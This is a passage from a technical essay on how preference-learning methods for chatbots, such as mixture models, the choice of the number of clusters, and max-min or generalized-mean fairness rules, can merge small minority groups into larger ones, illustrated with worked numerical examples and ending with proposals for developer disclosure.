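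Filtering also selects annotators' mistakes. If an annotator has exactly the same preferences as the global model but chooses its preferred response only 80 percent of the time, the filter removes those choices and keeps the other 20 percent. The annotator then appears in the training data to have the opposite preferences.

The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but it did only slightly better than ordinary training on disagreements. Most of its small advantage therefore comes from predicting preferences that the country shares with the global model. Its higher threshold of 0.7 also lets in comparisons on which the person and the global model mildly agree.

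The choice of comparisons did affect accuracy. In another test, when Oh and colleagues kept the same number of comparisons at random and applied the same weights, overall accuracy was 60.3 percent, against 63.7 percent when the global model selected them. The results didn't carry over well to Tülu 3, a larger reward model. Training on all of a country's data gave 62.9 percent, weighting alone gave 63.0, and the tuned combination gave 61.8.

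All of these tests need country labels, and some test sets may contain very few people. The study included countries with just over 20 respondents and set aside 15 percent of respondents for testing, which would be about four people in a country with 25. Oh and colleagues also warn that national groups can hide internal minorities. If C were a minority within Chile, a reward model for Chile could absorb it just as a model for the whole population does.

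### Increasing a small group's weight

The simplest way to give a labeled group more influence is to multiply its loss by a constant. Oversampling, which repeats the group's comparisons in the training data, has the same effect on average. Zhao and colleagues used multipliers of only 1.1 to 1.3 in the reweighting test above. Even so, accuracy was 3 points higher than with P-RLHF on rare styles and 2 points lower on common styles. Making one of the 5 percent styles count as much as the 60 percent style would take a multiplier of 12.

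Large multipliers can't make one reward fit groups with opposite preferences. In the pair where 90 percent of A, 20 percent of B and 10 percent of C choose the first response, the pooled share choosing it is 61.5 percent with ordinary weights. If all three groups count equally, the share is 40 percent, so a single reward model ranks the second response higher. It then predicts most of B's and C's choices correctly, but its accuracy over the whole population falls from 61.5 to 38.5 percent.

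Oversampling doesn't add information. Twelve copies of group C's 2,500 comparisons still contain only 2,500 independent choices, although BIC would be calculated as if there were 30,000. Giving the three groups equal weight also makes estimates of shared parameters noisier. With those weights, an average over all 50,000 comparisons would be about as precise as an unweighted average of 18,000.

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust them during training. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

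1. Pick a group with probability proportional to its size, and pick one of its comparisons at random.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\, \ell\, N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that comparison, $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the group's number.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model on the comparison, scaled by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

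The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how rarely the algorithm picks a small group. It is 20 for C and 1.7 for A. Over many rounds, each group's weight grows according to its average loss, regardless of the group's size. In tests with opinion data from around the world, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences between groups.

Like the worst-group held-out score, this method can treat an unpredictable group as a neglected one. Suppose the model already predicts everyone as well as possible. A's members choose one response 90 percent of the time, C's members 80 percent, and B's members 50 percent. The average losses are then 0.33, 0.50 and 0.69. If the weights start out equal and the algorithm runs for 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.01, B ends up with about 85 percent of the weight, C with 12 percent and A with 2 percent, so most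 of the training effort goes to B even though its loss can't fall any further.

The method needs group labels during both training and use, because it adds the group's name or description to the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also describe a compromise between the worst group's loss and the average loss.

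A minimum mixing weight, or weight floor, needs no labels and would stop EM from shrinking a small component until it disappears. With a floor of 5 percent, it would take 1.95 nats of evidence to assign a member of C to C rather than B, compared with 2.7 nats once C's component has lost half its weight.

A higher floor would bring more of C's members into C's component, but also more people from other groups. In the earlier example with 10 comparisons per person, a floor of 10 percent would raise the number of C's members there from 19 to 34 and the number of B's members from 4 to 19. A floor also prevents unnecessary components from emptying, so the developer can no longer treat a very low weight as a sign that K is too high.

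### Finding groups without labels

Of the methods here with published tests, M²PC comes closest to finding a minority without labels. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) developed it to predict how satisfied people are with emotional support conversations (*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*). Their dataset has 1,300 conversations in which people seeking help rated their human supporter's messages from one to five stars.

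M²PC starts with two copies of a language model, one for the majority and one for the minority. It assigns each user to the copy that gives that user's dialogues the lower perplexity, meaning the higher probability. It then trains each copy on its users and repeats both steps, for ten rounds in total. This is a form of EM with hard assignment and no mixing weights, so it carries the risk seen earlier that the minority's copy takes in many members of a larger group.

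M²PC has a fixed number of groups, two, so it can't be used to find a third. It may also depend on labels at the start, because Fu and colleagues initialize it with 20 user clusters for the majority and 20 for the minority. They had already classed users as the majority if more than 60 percent of their ratings were four or five stars. This rule put 81.4 percent of the conversations in the majority and 18.6 percent in the minority.

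These groups may differ in how generously they rate rather than in what they prefer. In the majority, 94 percent of emotional responses, such as reassurance, received four or five stars, compared with 91 percent of more practical responses, such as suggestions. In the minority, the figures were 44 and 33 percent. Fu and colleagues say the minority has an especially strong preference for emotional responses, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 3 in the majority. But in log-odds, the scale on which a Bradley-Terry model measures preferences, the gaps are nearly the same, at 0.44 for the majority and 0.47 for the minority.

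Both groups favor emotional responses by nearly the same amount, but the minority gives lower ratings overall. This difference would disappear in pairwise comparisons because a harsh rater marks down both responses. Fu and colleagues report better satisfaction estimates, particularly for underrepresented users, but the improvement may partly come from learning who tends to give low ratings.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of preference because it averages over every word in the data, and the rating is only a small part of the text. Two users could therefore end up in the same group because they discussed similar problems.

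Another way to search for unknown groups is to fit too many components and merge them afterwards. This makes a good starting point more likely. If each component starts from the choices of a random annotator, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 59 components starts from a member of C, compared with 40 percent for 10 components. But each of the 59 components then has only about 850 comparisons on average, or 11 for each of its 80 parameters.

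The merging rule then determines whether C stays separate. A rule that first merges the pair with the smallest total loss of likelihood has the same bias against small groups as a low K. Merging C with B lowers the log-likelihood by 349 nats, so the rule would merge them before merging two slightly different halves of A, which lowers it by 350.

A better rule for protecting small groups would use the loss per member of the smaller component. Merging C with B reduces the fit by about 10 nats for each member of C, while merging A's halves reduces it by about 1 nat per member. However, this rule can also preserve false groups. A component with 80 parameters gains about 40 nats from fitting noise, which is 4 nats per person in a group of 10. The developer should therefore measure the loss on new comparisons from the same people.

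More comparisons would help with assignments too, and a developer doesn't need to collect them from everyone. Suppose each annotator has made 10 choices and the mixture already has the right rewards and weights for B and C. About 98 people have a probability between 10 and 90 percent of belonging to C, and 39 of them do. Asking only these people for 40 more comparisons each would take about 3,900 comparisons, instead of 40,000 for all 1,000 annotators. C's component would then contain about 43 of C's 50 members, up from 19, and only about one member of B.

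This doesn't work if C has no component. A model with components for only A and B could assign C's members to B with probability close to 1, so they wouldn't be selected for more questions. The developer could instead ask a random sample of annotators for many more comparisons, but a sample of 50 would include only two or three members of C on average.

### Representing people without types

Methods that place each person on one or more continuous scales don't require choosing a number of types and have no component that could absorb C. But they can still move C's members towards more common preferences.

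Suppose the model assumes that people's positions follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\beta$ and variance $\tau^2$. A person's own choices suggest the position $b_i$, with an error variance of $v$. The model's best estimate combines the two:

$$\hat\beta_i = \bar\beta + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}\,(b_i - \bar\beta).$$

With A, B and C again at 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.55. If $v$ is 0.1 with 50 comparisons per person, the average estimate for C's members is 2.6, still clearly different from B's position. With 10 comparisons, $v$ is 0.5 and the average estimate is 1.8, closer to B's position than to C's own. This pull toward the mean is more gradual than losing a component, but with little data the result can be much the same.

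In the PAFO experiments, accuracy on rare styles varied widely by method. P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, more than doubled the single reward's accuracy. VPL, which uses a variational autoencoder to infer each user's vector from their choices, did slightly worse than the single reward. GPO, which learns to predict a user's preferences from examples, did only about 2 points better. For the 15 minority users in the second population, VPL and GPO both did worse than the single reward.

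VPL may have done poorly because of posterior collapse, in which the model learns to ignore the user's vector and makes the same predictions for everyone. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in VPL on simulated control tasks. In the test with writing styles, VPL's accuracy was within 2 points of the single reward's for both rare and common styles, which is what collapse would produce.

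P-RLHF also worked better for some users than others. In the second population, its accuracy was about 5 points higher for a user whose choices had 10 points more support from other users. The difference was nearly 8 points with the single reward and about 4 with PAFO.

Kalra and colleagues propose a method that does not require annotator identities or a preset number of types. For each comparison, it subtracts the features of the rejected option from those of the chosen one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. The method sets a new user's weights on these directions based on the user's answers to some questions.

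A group's size has little effect on which directions the basic version finds. If $d$ is the difference between two options, reversing the choice changes $d$ to $-d$, but the analysis depends on $dd^\top$, which stays the same. Choices can affect the directions only through the average difference, so the directions mostly describe how the options vary rather than what people prefer. For example, if the options vary a lot in how detailed they are, the method can find that direction even if only C cares about detail. It may miss the direction if the options hardly vary in detail, even if everyone cares about it.

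A version that uses annotator identities is more sensitive to group size. It learns features that place one person's choices close together and away from another person's. C's members make only 5 percent of the choices, so they influence these features less.

In either version, a member of C still has to answer enough questions for the method to estimate their weights. Kalra and colleagues report more accurate predictions than VPL's, including for new users whose preferences lay outside the range in the training data. This is encouraging for people with rare preferences, but the tasks involved controlling simulated cars and robots with a few known objectives, such as speed and avoiding collisions. Chatbot responses can differ in many more ways, so a preference that matters only to C is more likely to fall outside the directions the method keeps.

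## How the chosen number decides whose preferences count

A fairness rule that treats the fitted components as the groups can favor a different chatbot when K changes.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a chatbot, policies P and Q. P gives the members of A, B and C average utilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, while Q gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The developer uses the max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues, which picks the policy that is best for the worst-off component.

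If C has its own component, the rule picks Q, because the worst-off component gets 0.5 under Q and 0.1 under P. If C shares B's component, the rule uses only the average over that component's 400 members, which is $(350 \times 0.7 + 50 \times 0.1)/400 = 0.625$ under P and 0.5875 under Q. It therefore picks P, even though everyone's preferences and the fairness rule are the same as before.

The table shows the same calculation for other divisions, along with a rule that averages over components and gives each one equal weight.

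| Components | Worst-off, P | Worst-off, Q | Equal-weight average, P | Equal-weight average, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone together | 0.670 | 0.595 | 0.670 | 0.595 |
| A; B with C | 0.625 | 0.588 | 0.663 | 0.594 |
| A; B; C | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| A in two halves; B; C | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| A in four parts; B; C | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.583 |

Splitting A into identical parts does not change the max-min choice, because the worst-off component is still C. But it reduces C's weight in the equal-weight average from a third to a sixth, which changes the choice from Q back to P. Developers do use equal weights. Chidambaram and colleagues use an equal mix of their fitted models as a baseline, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports results with demographic groups weighted in proportion to size, equally, and in inverse proportion to size. In this example, inverse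 weighting would give C 82 percent of the total weight.

The max-min rule picks Q whenever C's members make up more than 20 percent of some component, so that component can include other annotators too. In the earlier example with 10 comparisons per person and no mixing weights, C's component held 44 members of C and 60 of B. C's share was about 42 percent, so the rule would pick Q.

Minimizing the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, gives the same reversal. With three components, C loses 0.4 under P compared with Q, while A and B each lose only 0.1 under Q compared with P, so Q is chosen. Merging C with B makes P the better policy for both remaining components, so P is chosen and nobody appears to have any regret.

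An average weighted by group size gives 0.67 for P and 0.595 for Q however the developer divides people up, so K affects the result only through errors in the estimates. But C always loses here, because P's small gain for 950 people outweighs C's large loss.

Other rules fall between the average and the worst case. A generalized mean combines the components' utilities $u_k$ with weights $w_k$ and an exponent $p$:

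$$M_p = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, u_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values put more emphasis on the worst-off. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the max-min rule corresponds to $p = -\infty$. With $p = -1$ and groups weighted by size, Q wins 0.594 to 0.538 if C is separate, but P wins 0.668 to 0.595 if C is merged with B. So the winner can depend on K even under a much milder rule than max-min.

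### Tuning K for prediction

Chidambaram and colleagues tune K on validation data, which is reasonable if the only aim is to predict choices. But a separate component for C improves the overall held-out score by only 0.007 nats per comparison, even though it determines whether C gets 0.5 or 0.1.

When BIC is used, the result can depend on an arbitrary choice about what $n$ counts. With a max-min rule, the developer ends up with Q if $n$ counts annotators and with P if it counts comparisons, because only the first convention gives C its own component. Few developers would think of setting $n$ as a decision about a minority.

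A developer could also consider fairness when choosing K, the number of clusters. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tests a training method that rescales rewards separately for each cluster of users. On the MovieLens film ratings, accuracy was 73.0 percent with one cluster and between 75.2 and 76.1 percent with 5 to 25 clusters. The disparity between clusters was smallest with 20 clusters, at 0.069, compared with 0.113 with 10 and 0.094 with 25. The disparity rose again with 30 or more, which the paper attributes to "sample starvation", meaning too little data in each cluster.

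These results support checking disparity as well as accuracy, since 20 and 25 clusters differ more in disparity than in accuracy. But disparity varies so much that chance may explain why 20 did best. Measuring disparity also requires dividing users into groups. The published disparity with a single cluster is 0.101, and one cluster can't differ from itself, so that figure must use some other division of the users. A developer who wants to choose K by its fairness to groups therefore has to choose the groups first.

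### Tuning K for decisions

Another view is that two people need separate components only if separating them would change what the system does. *Optimality-Based Clustering* (2021) groups people by the decisions that their preferences imply. In its test on diets, two clustering methods often recommended exactly the same food. But for some people, one method recommended diets far from what they ate, a sign that it had grouped them with people who had different preferences.

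By this standard, C needs its own component because having one changes the choice from P to Q. Two halves of A with different tastes in humor don't need separate components if both would get the same policy. The standard therefore avoids a weakness of likelihood, which can favor splitting A over separating C.

This method has two problems. The developer can't know that C prefers Q without first estimating C's preferences separately, so the method has to start with many components and merge them later. The number of components needed also depends on which policies are available. If a new policy gave all three groups 0.7, C would no longer need its own component, but it might need one again after the next update. The same thing happened in Chhan and colleagues' robot simulation, where the minority became undetectable once the robot could satisfy both groups.

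Choosing K by its effect on decisions also depends on the fairness rule. If the rule is an average weighted by group size, no division of the annotators changes the choice between P and Q, so a single component would be enough. This standard therefore can't determine how much weight a small group should get.

Grouping people by the decisions their preferences lead to can produce unexpected groups. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports an energy planning study that used each stakeholder's preferences to rank 691 possible plans. Each cluster of people with similar rankings contained a mix of the predefined stakeholder groups. A planner who gave each predefined group one representative could have missed the main disagreements.

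But that comparison used the correlation between entire rankings. Two people can disagree about the worst 600 plans and still want the same one built. A method that follows decisions closely should give more weight to the top of the ranking.

### Letting people name the groups

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that people affected by a system should be able to contest its categories as well as its outputs. A chatbot can offer varied answers and still rely on categories those people had no part in choosing. On this view, C's members could ask for separate treatment even if merging them with B gives a better BIC score.

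A person can also fully belong to more than one named group, such as a rural group and a religious one. Fitted components don't allow this because a person's responsibilities add up to one, so belonging more to one component means belonging less to the others.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies a standard suited to overlapping groups. Every group on a list should get welfare comparable to what it would get from its own best fixed lottery, which is a random choice among responses with set probabilities. A simplified version compares each group's utility with what it would get from whichever of P and Q is better for that group. Policy Q gives A and B 86 percent of their best and C 100 percent, while policy P gives A and B 100 percent and C only 20 percent. Requiring at least 80 percent for every listed group would rule out P only if C is on the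 list.

People disagree about which groups belong on such a list. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), 81.6 percent of participants mentioned racial minorities as marginalized, 23.1 percent mentioned women or men, 15.6 percent low-income people and 12.8 percent LGBTQ+ people. More liberal participants were more likely to mention racial, gender and LGBTQ+ groups, while men were less likely to mention gender groups. If at least 20 percent of participants had to mention a group for it to be included, the list would have two entries, and at 10 percent it would have four. This cutoff determines which groups count, much as K does, and its results depend on who takes part.

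Some preference types may also have no name. C's members might share an unusual taste for detail without knowing one another or thinking of themselves as a group. They are then unlikely to ask for recognition, and a clustering method may be the only way to find them. Consultation can also burden communities with unpaid labor and leave them tired of it, as *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* warns.

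Small named groups have the same data problems as small clusters. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes how researchers who train models to match survey groups had to drop some categories and combine others, such as divorced, separated and widowed people, to get a stable most common answer. The study reports results for 13 groups, which leaves out respondents who fit none of them. Within each group, training favored the most common answer over all others, including any chosen by a large minority.

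*Demographic Pluralism* selects the demographic attributes relevant to each question instead of using a fixed list. This is more flexible, but it means the system determines which differences matter each time.

### Individuals instead of groups

If groups hide so much disagreement, the individual may be the right unit to model. Gordon and colleagues (2022) showed that modeling annotators individually can recover minority views that majority voting removes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* and provide evidence of how much people within a demographic group differ.

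In one study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated chatbot responses for qualities such as toxicity. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every gender, political and ethnic group tested. A model trained for conservatives or for women would therefore still average over a lot of disagreement. Low agreement can also come from inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show that each person has stable preferences of their own.

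Ali and colleagues then trained models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than using the majority's rating for each response. This supports keeping disagreement in the data, but each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all also gave the model roughly three times as many training examples. A less toxic model isn't necessarily better at representing minorities, either.

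The main difficulty is that each participant rated only five responses, far too few to estimate a separate reward function. Using other participants' ratings helps, but it can pull the estimates for C's members towards the majority, as in the earlier example with positions on a line. If everyone gets the same chatbot, the developer still needs a rule for combining the preferences of 1,000 individuals.

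### The case against fine division

Dividing people more finely can give a few of them control over a worst-case rule. Suppose 10 members of A answered carelessly and the model gives them their own component, with an estimated utility of 0.3 under P and 0.05 under Q. The max-min rule now picks P, because the worst-off component gets 0.1 under P and 0.05 under Q. The 10 careless people have overruled C, the group the rule was supposed to protect. This concern is realistic because the smallest clusters in Yokota and Nakao's job-matching survey may have consisted partly of careless participants.

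People could also do this on purpose. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that annotators who understand how a system combines preferences may have reasons to misreport their own. They list as an unsolved problem how to protect minorities without enabling "targeted manipulation of subgroup models". In the running example, about 42 people could get their own component under BIC with $n$ = 1,000 by coordinating answers as distinctive as C's, and could then claim to hate every policy except their favorite.

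Noisy estimates cause trouble even when every group is honest and careful. Suppose every component has a true utility of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will average about 0.42 with 3 components and about 0.31 with 20. The rule then gives the most priority to whichever component has the lowest estimate, although that estimate is lowest only by chance. Smaller components will usually have standard errors above 0.1.

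These are strong objections to combining many tiny components with a pure max-min rule, but weaker reasons to merge C with B. Merging replaces C's utility with an average that mostly describes B, so it doesn't improve the estimate of C's utility. In the example, C's true utility under P is 0.1, while the merged component's is 0.625. If the developer estimated C's utility under each policy separately, with independent standard errors of 0.1, the estimates would correctly rank Q above P for C more than 99 percent of the time.

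The developer can also collect more data where the estimates are worst. Asking each of C's 50 members for another 150 comparisons would halve the standard error of an average over their choices. This would add 7,500 comparisons, or 15 percent, to the 50,000 already collected.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes how to divide a limited number of queries so that every group reaches a minimum utility. For groups that don't overlap, the procedure is:

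1. Within each group, sort the possible queries by how much utility each would recover.
2. Select just enough of the top queries in each group to bring it to the minimum.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on the most valuable remaining queries, whichever group they come from.

This gives the highest average utility possible while meeting every minimum. But the developer needs to know the groups and the value of each query in advance, and both are hardest to estimate for a small group. If the budget is too small to meet every minimum, someone still has to decide which group falls short.

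A less extreme fairness rule would help too. The generalized mean with $p = -1$, weighted by component size, doesn't give 10 people the same power as 600. It still picks Q when the 10 careless people have their own component, though only by 0.536 to 0.533. Asking some questions twice, as described earlier, could also identify the careless people before the rule uses their component.

### When a system stops asking questions

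A chatbot can ask which group a user belongs to instead of guessing. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyzes when asking is worthwhile and shows that a system can get the best average result by never asking, while leaving the minority worse off.

In their model, a user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences about a response, such as whether an email should start with a greeting. People in one cluster start with "no" for every preference, and people in the other start with "yes". Each preference then flips with probability $p$, which is below one half. The system knows the size of each cluster and the value of $p$, but not the user's cluster. It asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it makes $B$ wrong guesses, the user's utility is

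$$U = n - k - B.$$

In an example with 10 preferences and a minority of 5 percent, the same share as C, one question reveals the user's cluster if $p = 0$, so everyone gets a utility of 9. If the system assumes, without asking, that every user is in the majority, 95 percent of users get 10 and the minority gets 0. The average is 9.5, so a system that maximizes average utility doesn't ask. Without noise, a question raises average utility only if the minority's share is above $1/n$, which is 10 percent here.

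For a minority this small, asking no questions is best at every level of noise. Average utility is $9.5 - 9p$ without questions and at most $9 - 9p$ after one or more, even if the answers reveal the cluster with certainty. With 30 preferences, the threshold falls to 3.3 percent, so the system would ask one question if there were little noise.

Park and colleagues then add a penalty for inequality. They sum $U^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ over users, where a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to people with low utility. With $\gamma = 0$ only the average matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches infinity the rule maximizes the lowest utility. Some aversion to inequality favors asking. In the example without noise, $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to multiplying everyone's utilities, so leaving the minority at 0 makes the product 0, the worst possible result.

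But more aversion to inequality doesn't always mean more questions. Park and colleagues show that the best number of questions can rise with $\gamma$ at first and later fall back to zero. If $p$ is above zero, every combination of preferences exists somewhere in the population, so whatever the system guesses, someone wants the exact opposite. Under the max-min rule, the system can then only minimize the number of these people, which it does by finding the least likely combination of the remaining preferences and guessing its opposite.

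This result depends on applying max-min to individuals. If the rule instead compared the two clusters' average utilities, and there were little noise, asking one question would give both clusters an average of nearly 9. Max-min over individuals can therefore leave the minority cluster worse off than max-min over clusters.

Park and colleagues also used the sushi rankings of 5,000 people to test how many questions to ask. They counted each person's top two kinds out of ten as liked and the rest as not liked, and each question lowered utility by 0.3 instead of 1. The best number of questions was 4 when only the average mattered, 9 with $\gamma = 5$ and 10 with $\gamma = 10$. The best number didn't fall back to zero because the penalty was small enough that everyone still had a utility of 7 after all ten questions.

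The model has only two clusters, and the system is given their exact sizes. A real system has to estimate the clusters and their sizes, for example by fitting a mixture. If the mixture has no component for C, the system will act as if C's share were zero, and won't ask a question even when asking would be worthwhile for a 5 percent minority.

### What a developer could disclose

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) points out that choosing how to combine preferences is a separate decision from measuring them, and this decision can change the outcome. The choice of K is often harder for outsiders to notice because it looks like part of the measurement. An and Du ask who should choose such settings and how to make the choices transparent and open to challenge. Publishing K, the rule used to choose it, the size of each component and the results for other values of K would be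 a start.

The rule for choosing K matters because several values may be defensible. In *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), a survey on ethical principles for AI, the elbow rule supported either 5 or 11 clusters. The paper reports that the researchers chose 5 because it was easier to interpret. Readers know that a finer division was plausible, but they can't tell whether it would have revealed a distinct small group.

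The developer couldn't tell from component sizes alone that C is missing, because two components would give groups of 600 and 400, and neither size would raise concern. Results for larger values of K are more informative, especially if they include the policy that the fairness rule would choose for each K. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* comes close to this by reporting accuracy and disparity for a range of cluster numbers.

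The developer could also state the smallest group the method was likely to find. For BIC in the running example, this is 42 or 62 people, depending on $n$. Readers would then know not to treat the absence of a small component as evidence that everyone fits one of the large ones.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends stating whose judgments define success, such as those of the whole population, a country or a smaller group. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* goes further and asks for ways to trigger a revision when a system's outputs conflict with people's experience. Without such a process, C's members could learn that a different K would have served them better but have no way to change it.

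For the running example, the disclosure could fit in a few lines. The developer used two components, with 600 and 400 members, because two gave the best BIC when $n$ was the number of comparisons. With three components, a group of 50 splits off from the group of 400, and the max-min choice changes from P to Q.
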